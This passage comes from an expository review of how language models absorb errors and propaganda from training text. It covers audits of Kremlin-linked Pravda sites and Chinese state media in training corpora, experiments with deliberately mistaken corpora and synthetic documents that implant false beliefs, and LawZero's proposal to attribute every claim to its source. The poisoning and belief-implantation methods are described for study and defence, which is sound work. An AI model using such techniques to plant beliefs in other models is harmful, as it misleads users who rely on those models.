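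Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the audit for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, and for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from two countries, several times each. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories on subjects mainstream outlets hadn't covered. They attributed this to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, and saw little evidence that anyone had manipulated the models. They acknowledged that their sample was small and that they couldn't rule out a campaign aimed at particular voids.

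A much larger study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), came to a similar conclusion. Greene and Shapiro generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. The answers agreed with Kremlin narratives less than 10% of the time, even when the questions came from the propaganda itself. Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher figures in earlier work mainly to its small scale. But a small sample makes an estimate less certain without pushing it upwards, so the choice of questions is probably the better explanation.

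*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), an audit by the Global Disinformation Index, also fits this pattern. It deliberately looked at subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. On contested subjects, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it includes sites outside the Pravda network and claims that are merely contested. Still, the studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers. Chatbots do well where many independent authors have written about a subject and badly where the only available text comes from one side. In a data void, the reader doesn't have the three independent sources that Dawid and Skene's model needs, whether or not somebody created the void on purpose.

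These audits are weak evidence about training, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a Pravda article it was never trained on. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a very small share of the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release, but it could matter on subjects that few other sites cover.

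An archived page doesn't necessarily end up in a model. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. They couldn't test Pravda this way because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared. DFRLab's prediction that the material will almost certainly skew future models is therefore unconfirmed.

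There is firmer evidence that coordinated text from the Chinese state has reached training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages that also appear in news articles the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, and in up to 24% of the documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a reader who discounted those sites would still miss most of the copying.

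## Experiments with models trained on mistaken authors

Nobody knows exactly which sentences in a web corpus are false, so it is hard to tell how authors' mistakes affect a commercial model. Some researchers have therefore built or chosen corpora whose mistakes they understand, trained models on them, and compared the output with both the facts and what the authors wrote.

### Two solutions to every problem

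Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, used a program to write 5,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives. Each problem appears twice, once with a right solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the text indicates which is right.

One of the problems is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the answer is 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random slips, such as arriving at 2x + 11. In another, a single false rule produces all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type. The rule a(b + c) = ab + c, for instance, turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 every time. The random slips resemble the independent mistakes that Condorcet's theorem assumes, while the false rule resembles an error that many authors learned from the same bad textbook.

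Researchers usually test such a model by comparing the right answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the right one gets more probability. This comparison isn't neutral. The random mistakes in a problem could take twelve different forms on average. Suppose a network has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which mistake goes with which problem. It would give the right answer 50% and each wrong one about 4%, so the right answer would win every comparison even though the network leans neither way. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the possible mistakes:

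share = P(right) / [P(right) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)].

A network that only reproduces the frequencies in the corpus gets a share of exactly 50%, however many forms the mistakes can take.

The log loss used in training is lowest when a model matches those frequencies, so a higher share increases it slightly. At a share of 59%, the average loss for the choice between right and wrong is 0.71, compared with 0.69 at 50%.

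Krestnikov's model with 86 million parameters departed in this way. Its share against random mistakes was 59.0%, or 59.4% with a differently built corpus. Three smaller models had shares of 19% to 44%, but the measure is biased against small models because they put probability on wrong answers they have never seen. A model with 3.5 million parameters gave the right answer only 64% even after training on a similar corpus with no mistakes. On the usual pairwise comparison, the 86-million-parameter model would have scored 87%, and even the smallest would have seemed to rate right answers as more likely.

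When the errors followed consistent false rules, models of every size showed no preference for the right answer. They gave it the higher probability 43.5% to 48.8% of the time. Shorter strings tend to get more probability, so Krestnikov also compared only answers of equal length, and the range was then 46.7% to 49.3%. He found the same with Wikipedia paragraphs in which he had replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text gave the original paragraph the higher probability 46% to 49% of the time.

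When a mistake is consistent, its frequency determines which answer the model favours. When 60% of the solutions in the corpus followed the false rule, the smallest model favoured the wrong answer on 72% of the problems. When 80% did, it favoured the wrong answer on 90%. Random mistakes had much less effect, even when they were common. When they outnumbered right answers by four to one, the 86-million-parameter model still gave right answers a 36% share, compared with their 20% share of the corpus.

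These results fit the theory of estimating facts from fallible authors. The corpus with a false rule is like two authors who contradict each other about everything, so a reader who has only those two can't tell which to believe. The random corpus gives the reader more evidence, because the right solutions follow rules and the wrong ones don't. But this difference had little effect on the probabilities the network assigned. As Krestnikov puts it, the training objective has no built-in "truth compass".

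### Mistakes that a network can predict

Networks may discount random mistakes because they can't predict them. Krestnikov tested this on larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, using problems not seen in training. Each wrong solution adds a number from a fixed table of ten to a product. The last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determines which entry is added. If the entry for 3 is 7, for example, 23 × 4 comes to 99 instead of 92, and a network can learn to predict this. In harder versions, the choice depends on the sum of two or three digits, or of all the numbers in the problem.

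| How the corpus picks the wrong answer | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| By the sum of all the numbers (never learned) | 53.2% to 56.1% |
| By the sum of two or three digits (partly learned) | 47.6% to 49.2% |
| By one digit (learned best) | 43.1% to 44.7% |
| By one false rule throughout | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 96.4% to 99.0% |

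(The ranges cover the sizes that Krestnikov tested in each case. He tried the versions with two and three digits only at 418 and 474 million parameters.)

The share fell below 50% when the network could learn which mistake to expect. In models with 474 million parameters, the right answer still got 65% when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong answer that the digit indicated. The rest of the lost share went to other wrong answers, so the network may just have become less sure of its arithmetic rather than come to favour the mistake. Krestnikov can't separate these explanations, because he kept only ratios of probabilities and deleted the models. A single false rule is even easier to predict, yet it left the share at about 50%. This suggests that predictability alone doesn't explain the fall, although the comparison is rough because the set of possible wrong answers was different.

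The advantage over random mistakes may also depend on the network's design. All the models in the table use a recent design called Qwen3. A model of about the same size with the older GPT-2 design had a share of only 51%.

The right answer did beat one consistent rule, which added the same constant to the first multiplication in a solution and left every later step correct. The right answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Perhaps the correct steps in the rest of the solution count against the rule. If so, a false claim would be easier to discount when its author gets related matters right, but nobody has tested that.

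He originally thought that compression explained his results. A network that predicts text well can be used to compress it, and correct arithmetic needs only a few rules, whereas random mistakes have to be stored separately. If compression were why networks favour right answers, a more complicated false system should lose more probability than a simple one.

Two experiments seemed to confirm this until Krestnikov counted all the possible mistakes. In one, the wrong solutions followed false rules picked at random. The right answer won 47% of pairwise comparisons when there was one false rule and 79% when there were two, but its share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In the other, he made a single false rule more complicated by having it store 64 constants instead of one. The right answer rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one wrong answer in the corpus, but fell from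 55.6% to 51.3% against everything the rule could have produced. The network had spread its probability over more wrong answers, so each one was easier to beat.

Krestnikov has withdrawn his claims that more complicated falsehoods lose more, that the effect appears at every model size, and that consistent errors do better than the truth. He now treats compression, which is still in the paper's title, as the idea that motivated the work. The nine-point advantage at 86 million parameters therefore has no established cause.

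### Chess players who blunder differently

If the right answer has a 50% share of the probability and twelve wrong ones have about 4% each, a model that always writes the most likely answer will be right every time. When Krestnikov had his 86-million-parameter models write the most likely option at each step, the one trained on random mistakes solved 53% of new problems and the one trained on a false rule solved 36%. At 12 million parameters the figures were 47% and 32%, although the share had not favored right answers at that size.

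Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks words according to their probabilities. Lower temperatures favour likely words more strongly, usually by raising each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescaling. Suppose 40% of chess players would find the best move in some position, and 10% would make each of six different blunders. A model that matches these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the weights before rescaling are 0.4² = 0.16 for the best move and 0.1² = 0.01 for each blunder, so the model plays the best move 0.16/0.22 ≈ 73% of the time. Near zero, it almost always plays the best move.

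In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of temperature on real games. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the written moves of about a billion games from the website Lichess. Nobody told the networks the rules or showed them the board. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and others had limits of 1300 and 1500. The researchers then had each network play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to estimate the network's rating.

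At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500, above every player they had learned from. At a temperature of 1 they had no such advantage, as the theory predicts. A model that matches the frequencies plays each move like a player drawn at random from the group, so on average it can't beat the group's best player. (The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position.)

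Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the network with a limit of 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This pattern is consistent with weak players mostly playing reasonable moves and blundering at different moments.

The network with a limit of 1500 didn't exceed its sources. Zhang and colleagues think its players' moves were too similar, and they found less variety in them than in the weaker groups' moves. Their measurement mostly covers openings and endgames, because positions in the middle of a game rarely occur twice. If they are right, the weaker players came closer to meeting the condition of independent mistakes.

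The networks could therefore play better than any of the people whose moves they had learned to predict. This counts against the claim that a model's outputs are what an author would say, unless the "author" can be a crowd that votes on every move. The experiment doesn't show that a model can go beyond what the crowd collectively finds. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't have devised.

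### When most authors are wrong

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, distinguishes three ways a model can do better than its sources: denoising, selection and generalization. The team invented a world of fictional people and places, wrote sentences about it on behalf of simulated experts, and trained existing models further on those sentences. The models could not have learned anything about this world from their earlier next-word training.

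The chess result was an example of denoising. Abreu and colleagues gave each of 100 experts a random fifth of the facts and a false belief about each of the others. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but only about as many as a single expert at a temperature of 1. Although each expert was wrong four times out of five, the answers were names, and the experts' errors were spread over many different names. If 20 experts write the right name and the other 80 are spread over 50 wrong ones, the right name is easily the most common. On yes-or-no questions, where all the wrong experts would give the same answer, a majority vote would fail.

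That doesn't work if most people share a misconception, but selection can still work if those who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. Suppose nine people in ten make the same mistake about a point of law, and the tenth is a lawyer who gets it right. If all ten write about it equally often, 90% of the sentences on it are false, but if the lawyer writes about it twenty times as often as each of the others, 69% are true. In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but tended to write about those, and with enough experts the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

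Selection is probably important on the web, where people tend to write about their own trades, but it depends on people writing because they know the subject, not because they are paid to. The marketing department whose brochure praised the blood-pressure drug may also write about it more than anyone else.

Generalization produces answers that none of the experts knew. For example, one expert might know which town a singer was born in and another might know which country the town is in, but neither knows the singer's country. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on single facts like these, along with 80,000 examples of combining two facts known to the same expert. The model then combined facts from different experts correctly 34% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from shortcuts based on word association. When it could write down the intermediate step, it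 succeeded more than 60% of the time.

So a model can write a true sentence that none of the authors it learned from would have written or could have confirmed. It still depends on them for the separate facts, so if the expert on towns is wrong about the country, the combination will be wrong too.

### Models that have read only old text

In all of these corpora, somebody was right about each fact, or at least about its parts. Errors that nearly everyone shared are a harder case, and old books contain many of them. To test this case, researchers have trained models from scratch on text published before a certain date. Telling a present-day model to answer as if it were 1900 is a poor test because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out, it does not reliably remove later knowledge.

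*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest of three prominent English examples. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is smaller. Its *Pre-1900 Corpus* includes newspapers that kept publishing until 1946 or 1955, so the cutoff depends on the date recorded for each issue.

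Much of this text contains scanning errors. In one passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald green" was scanned as "e^merald ^reen". Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. These errors are mostly like Krestnikov's random slips, since they don't bias a model towards any particular false claim. Newer scanning software based on language models makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which would be worse for these experiments.

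Luo and colleagues gave the models descriptions of 1,744 historical events and asked what each event was and when it happened. The table shows how often the versions trained to follow instructions could add correct information about an event, and how often they also gave the right year.

| Model | Last year of text | Parameters | Events before the cutoff: information / with year | Events after the cutoff: information / with year |
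|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% / 34.5% | 0.9% / 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% / 6.2% | 0.6% / 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1899 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% / 5.6% | 0.2% / 0.0% |

The low figures after the cutoff do not rule out later books in the corpus. TypewriterLM gave correct information and the year for only about one in sixteen of the earlier events, most of which its corpus presumably covers. If the corpus also included books about a hundred later events, the test might detect about six of them.

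Some later text got into the training data. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to journals that the library had dated by the year the series began. An early version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his legislation, and the current version has also learned some facts about the Second World War and the postwar division of Germany.

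Modern knowledge may also have entered talkie through its conversational training, because Levine and colleagues used recent Claude models to judge its replies and hold practice conversations with it. The model's score for earlier events rose from 2.9% in its base version to 34.5% in its conversational one, but modern knowledge probably doesn't account for most of that rise. TypewriterLM also improved, from 0.9% to 6.2%, even though its training replies used only words from old source passages and a short list of function words. Both models seem to have contained information that they didn't produce when merely continuing text.

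Researchers also test cutoffs by measuring a model's log loss on descriptions of events from different years. For talkie, the loss rises after 1930, most noticeably for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. TypewriterLM shows a similar rise around its own cutoff, and a modern comparison model doesn't. But the loss is averaged over many events, so a few leaked books would hardly affect it.

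*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) shows how much such a test can miss. Liu wanted to train a model on Chinese texts composed before 1840, and first dated books by the earliest dynasty name in their opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. After Liu redated and cleaned the books, the new model's loss rose clearly for later events, by 38% relative to a modern model. Yet an audit of the corpus found problems that none of the tests on the model had revealed: at least four books that seemed to have been written after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its editor of 1924.

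### What the old authors got wrong

These models predict writers from their period well. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, most of them by little-known authors. The right answer is usually the one in the text, so a model has to match the writer's knowledge and point of view. One question asks how an Indian nationalist historian would have judged Thomas Macaulay's role in bringing Western education to India. His 1922 book credits Indians, while one of the wrong answers comes from a colonial government report that credits Macaulay.

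Underwood and colleagues compared talkie with what its makers call its modern twin, a model of the same design trained on web text. Of several possible answers, talkie's base version gave the period answer the highest probability on 44% of the questions about knowledge and inference, and the twin did so on 34%. On passages with a missing phrase or sentence, the scores were 40% and 18%. The twin's training text included far more about what later turned out to be true, but that didn't make the twin better at predicting people who hadn't read about it. Some of the wrong answers were only too modern in style, which also favours talkie. When models had to write their own answers, commercial ones did better than the historical ones.

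This supports the claim that next-word training produces models of authors, but it doesn't show what happens when old text contains enough evidence to show that its authors were wrong. The aether, the substance once thought to carry light, may be a suitable test, since Albert Michelson and Edward Morley published an experiment in 1887 that failed to detect it. But most physicists still believed in the aether in 1899, so a model would have to weigh the evidence better than they did to reject it.

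Levine and colleagues propose tests of this kind but don't report results for any of them. They cite a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They also suggest using inventions from after talkie's cutoff, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the photocopying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942.

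It does include a more modest experiment, in which models trained on old text were given a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked to write new ones. One example program encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places. Talkie wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. No author in its corpus could have written that line, although the prompt supplied everything else in the program. All the correct solutions were either a single simple line or a small change to an example, and models trained on the web did far better.

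Leaks and talkie's small size would make a more ambitious test hard to interpret. If talkie described a photocopier, a single misdated journal could be the reason. If it failed to, it might be too small to reason from the evidence. The modern twin helps a little, because if it can state a fact, a network of that size can represent it. But the twin's web training data could have contained that fact, and repeating a fact is much easier than working it out.

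A larger model would make failures more informative. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But Luo and colleagues expect leaks to become a bigger problem as these models grow, so a success might be even harder to trust.

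## Training data that records who said what

The developers of talkie and TypewriterLM used each document's date to decide what to leave out of the corpus. They could instead have kept every document and put a source label in front of it, giving its date, its author and where it appeared. The network would then have had these details as context when predicting the text. In an ordinary corpus, a network often has to infer from the wording who is writing, and a label removes some of that uncertainty.

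### What a label adds

In the earlier example, the sentence "The drug works" raised the chance that the blood-pressure drug works from 30% to 48% when either the copywriter or the trial statistician might have written the page. The chance should rise only to 37% if a label shows that the page is the company's brochure, but to 89% if it shows that the page is the trial report. Labels also show which sentences share a source, so a network could estimate how reliable each source is, much as Dawid and Skene's method does for observers.

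Labeling a text with its source doesn't change what next-word training rewards. If the label marks the text as a drug brochure, the best prediction is still the text most likely to come next in such a brochure. Labels may therefore improve a network's estimate of whether the drug works without giving anyone a new way to get that estimate from it.

In 2019, Nitish Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce trained CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on documents that each began with a code for their source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum. Users could pick a code to get text in that source's style, or calculate which source was most likely to have produced a given sentence. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies mixed with a large amount of junk text. The junk greatly reduced the number of biographical facts the models stored, but putting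 a website's name at the start of the documents recovered much of the loss, even though the researchers hadn't told the models which websites were worth learning from.

Later researchers tried this on real web pages. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts the website's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain documents, because models trained only on labelled text did worse on prompts without labels.

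Some labels help much more than others. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with each page's full web address needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score on nine tests that an ordinary model reached after 100 billion. Labels for the page's educational quality, or for its topic and format, made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that neither the domain name nor the rest of the address helps as much alone as the full address does. The domain usually indicates a page's format and quality, and the rest usually indicates its topic. Perhaps addresses help more than quality scores because they are more specific and let the model learn what a website is like from its other pages.

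These results concern how fast a model learns, and they don't show that a model trained with addresses is less likely to repeat a website's mistakes. The final stretch of training on plain documents makes the model convenient to use, but it also means the model must again infer who the author is.

### Tags that a network learned to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested more directly whether a network can learn which sources to believe. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings, so Cleopatra might become "xyz". They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. One was questions and answers that used the aliases, such as a question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". The other was definitions like "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where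 "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for a source.

Definitions with one of the two tags always fitted the answers, and definitions with the other never did. The tags were meaningless, so the model could learn which to trust only by comparing the definitions with the answers in other documents.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. All the definitions were correct, but some had the reliable tag and others the unreliable one. The model learned to predict both kinds almost equally well, with nearly the same training loss. But when it was later asked about the new aliases, it answered better if the definition had come with the reliable tag.

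That is a small version of what a reader of testimony should do, and it came from ordinary next-word training. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It was also stronger when the tags more reliably indicated whether a definition fitted the answers, and it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

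The researchers couldn't explain one result. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. This didn't happen when they ran both stages of training together.

"Reliable" in this experiment also means only that a source agreed with the question-and-answer pairs, which are text too. If those pairs had repeated one source's mistakes, the model would presumably have learned to treat that source as reliable. When the tags were highly dependable, the model used wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though the answers in its training data showed which were wrong.

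### Documents marked as false

A label can also be an explicit warning. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that presented false claims as true, then measured how far the models' answers agreed with those claims. In one version, each document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the notice also pointed out which parts were false.

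The warnings made a difference only for egregious falsehoods. More plausible false claims took hold about as firmly as they did without a warning. Making the warnings more conspicuous didn't help, and neither did replacing the documents with conversations that carried a warning.

Log loss may explain this. A network that has to predict a false claim after a warning can lower its loss either by learning that documents with this warning make the claim or by learning the claim itself. Both work equally well on that document, and unless other text contradicts the claim, training doesn't penalize the network for repeating it elsewhere. An egregious claim conflicts with far more of what a model has already learned than a plausible one does. In the experiment with random tags, the conflict came from the questions and answers. If this is right, a label affects what a network believes only when something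 else in training penalizes the network for ignoring it.

Models that can read a statement about reliability don't necessarily use it correctly either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test in which two models, Gemma and Qwen, answered multiple-choice exam questions after reading that a source had picked a particular option. The prompt also stated how often the source was right. With four options, and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, a source that is right a fraction r of the time should multiply the odds of the option it picks by

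3r / (1 − r).

A source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its answer should not change the odds of the option it names. Those odds should be divided by about 6 if the source is right 5% of the time and by 33 if it is right 1% of the time, and a source that is never right should rule its option out. Instead, both models moved substantially towards the source's option at 25% and even at 0%, and they moved further towards it at 1% than at 5%.

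Models differ a good deal in this respect. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models with a source that always suggested a wrong answer, but which the prompt described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. By the paper's measure, Gemma followed the suggestion 1.3% of the time when the stated reliability was 20% and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. Claude's rates were 2.6% and 20.3%. Qwen3-32B followed sources with low and high stated reliability at similar rates. These two studies concern prompts, not training, but they show that a model can have information about a source without weighing it as probability theory requires.

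### One brochure sentence in LawZero's design

Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero proposes to change both the labels and the task. Instead of continuing text, the network, which Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

This requires everything in the training data to be a statement that is either true or false, but much of what people write is neither, and much of the rest is false. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, Bengio (2025) describes a "truthification pipeline" that solves both problems by adding context. "Hello!" becomes the true statement that a certain person said "Hello!" on a certain occasion, and "The Earth is flat" becomes the true statement that a certain website says the Earth is flat.

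The pipeline turns every source into two kinds of records. A communication act records that a named author said something, and where and when they said it. A factual record states that something is true, and is reserved for directly measured values, the output of computations that someone has run, and proven statements. Everything else becomes a communication act by default, including the claims in scientific papers, which Bengio puts in the same category as tweets.

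Here is how the documents about the blood-pressure drug might come out (the details are invented).

| In the source | In the rewritten corpus | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| Brochure: "The drug works" | The company's marketing department stated in a brochure in March 2025: "The drug works" | Communication act |
| Brochure: "Feel young again" | The company's marketing department wrote in a brochure in March 2025: "Feel young again" | Communication act |
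| Doctor's note: "Patient feels better" | Dr Lee wrote in a patient's file on 4 May 2025: "Patient feels better" | Communication act |
| Monitor log: 150 | Monitor 12 recorded 150 for patient 7 at 9:05 on 4 May 2025 | Factual |

The brochure's sentence now appears only inside a record of who wrote it. That record is true even if the drug is useless, so a network can treat the record as entirely true without treating any claim about the drug as true.

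On its own, this would still leave the network free to learn only about brochures. So the design adds a rule for training. A component that Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer proposes hidden variables, in the form of sentences, that might account for a record. Whenever somebody asserts x, one of the hidden variables has to be "x is true". To explain why the marketing department wrote "The drug works", the network therefore has to give a probability that the drug does work. It can also consider other explanations, such as "The company would have written this whatever the trials showed". ("Feel young again" asserts nothing, so it doesn't call for a truth variable.)

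The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that each statement should have given all the records. It starts from a prior, a probability for every possible account of the world before any evidence, which favours accounts with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues write it as

Pₙ(statement) = P₀(statement | all n records),

where P₀ is the prior. They require a training penalty that reaches zero only when every one of the network's answers equals this posterior.

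Suppose the prior gives the drug a 50% chance of working. As before, the copywriter's brochure raises this to 57%, because she praises 92% of good drugs and 68% of useless ones, which multiplies the odds by 0.92/0.68, or 1.35. Suppose also that the monitor readings are 20 times as likely if the drug does nothing as if it works. The odds then fall to 1.35/20, or 0.068, and the probability that the drug works falls to about 6%.

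Anyone can now put three different questions to the network. Did the marketing department write that the drug works? The answer is yes, with near certainty. Would another copywriter with the same habits write that it works? The probability is

0.06 × 0.92 + 0.94 × 0.68 = 0.69.

The probability that the drug works is 6%. An ordinary next-word model that continues a brochure gives something like the 69%. The calculation also contains the 6%, but it can be obtained only by asking in factual syntax, the form that states something as true without attributing it to anyone.

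This is the most direct response yet to the premise that a model answers every question by continuing a text as its likely author would. Bengio and colleagues argue that rewriting the training data adds information and removes none, so anyone could recover ordinary next-word predictions by asking about statements of the form "the text continues with this word". The network could therefore still write brochures, but predicting what an author would write would be only one of several kinds of question it could answer.

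The design also changes the effect of repetition. If 150 websites in the Pravda network publish the same claim, the corpus gains 150 true records that they published it. The truth of the claim is only one possible explanation for those records. Another is that the websites copy each other. Bengio and colleagues expect this to partly protect against people who plant text for AI systems to learn from, but not against attacks on the rewriting program or on the data as a whole.

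### What the design leaves open

The paper specifies what the rewriting must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. A news article may quote a minister summarizing a report written by the minister's staff, and the program has to determine how many communication acts this involves and who performed each one. The corpora for TypewriterLM and Lüshi-1840 contained errors even in simple dates. Copied text is harder still, because labeling articles by website would usually have failed to identify the Chinese state as the source of its articles in CulturaX.

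Measurements also need care, because a blood pressure cuff can be faulty. When a faulty cuff wrongly reads 150, recording the number as the monitor's reading leaves the network to infer the fault, but recording it as the patient's actual pressure puts a falsehood in the form reserved for facts.

In a 2026 interview with Bengio for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested a quick way to start. Existing language models could label who said what, when and where, and draw up a list of verified facts, with some human oversight. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan, but that these early, scrappy systems probably wouldn't meet the conditions of the mathematical guarantees. The guarantees require training a network from scratch on rewritten data, but LawZero also intends to train existing models further and measure whether they become more honest.

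In the experiments with warnings, the models had already learned from ordinary text, and adding a notice to the new documents did little. LawZero's design would label everything from the beginning and train the network to give a separate probability for each claim. The failure of the warnings is a reason to doubt that changing the syntax would be enough without also changing the training, but it doesn't refute the design.

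LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Most of the paper's theorems concern whether training might produce a network with harmful goals. The argument that the answers follow the facts depends mostly on two assumptions, which Bengio and colleagues defend informally.

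### Do facts explain statements best?

One assumption in the paper, called factual latent dominance ("latent" means hidden), is that with enough data, the best explanations of what people say will typically give a central role to facts about the world, not only to facts about what other people have said.

Bengio and colleagues give three reasons. States of the world generally cause people's beliefs, which cause their statements, so an account that includes these causes should predict the statements better. A single fact can also explain many statements in different places, each of which would otherwise need its own explanation. Finally, facts constrain each other. Two people can make contradictory claims about whether a drug works, but both claims can't be true.

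A shared explanation can greatly reduce the number of bits needed to encode a set of reports. Suppose 100 statisticians write about the drug independently, each is right 95% of the time, and 95 of them write that it works. A network that treats each report as a separate coin toss needs 100 bits to encode them. A network that first uses one bit to record a single hidden variable, whether the drug works, needs only about 29 more for the reports, or about 30 in total.

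The statement "informed people agree that the drug works" also takes one bit to record, and it predicts the 100 reports as accurately as "the drug works" does. The calculation gives good reason to expect a hidden variable common to many authors' statements, but that variable need not be the fact itself. When three doctors all relied on the same brochures, their reports shared the brochures' claims.

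To test the assumption, Bengio and colleagues propose inspecting the candidate hidden variables that the Explainer generates, asking about the same claim in both kinds of syntax, and checking whether the answers are consistent across contexts. These tests could reveal a network that explains statements only by other statements. They would be less useful against a network whose explanations are worded as facts but represent opinions. That possibility leads to the other assumption.

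### Could "x is true" come to mean "informed people agree on x"?

The design forces the network to use a variable named "the drug works", but this doesn't guarantee that the network interprets the variable as meaning that the drug works. The paper assumes adequate natural language semantics, which means that with enough data and computation, the network won't confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement. If a sentence is ambiguous, its probability should reflect the ambiguity.

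This is a new form of the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator, since a network that treats "x is true" as "experts accept x" would give the right answer whenever the experts are right. Bengio and colleagues think their design has an advantage over the one Christiano and colleagues imagined, in which the hidden variables had no names, so nobody could tell where in the network to look for an answer. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the observations and the hidden variables are both in ordinary language, and the network can apply what it has learned about words in one to the other.

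They call their main argument semantic anchoring. The sentence "The drug works" has to fit with its paraphrases and translations, with whatever it entails or contradicts, and with measurements. A network that gave it some private meaning would have to track the difference everywhere, which requires a longer description and so has a lower prior probability. Existing language models also handle meaning well, and the paper argues that a Predictor that learns its task should inherit a comparable ability.

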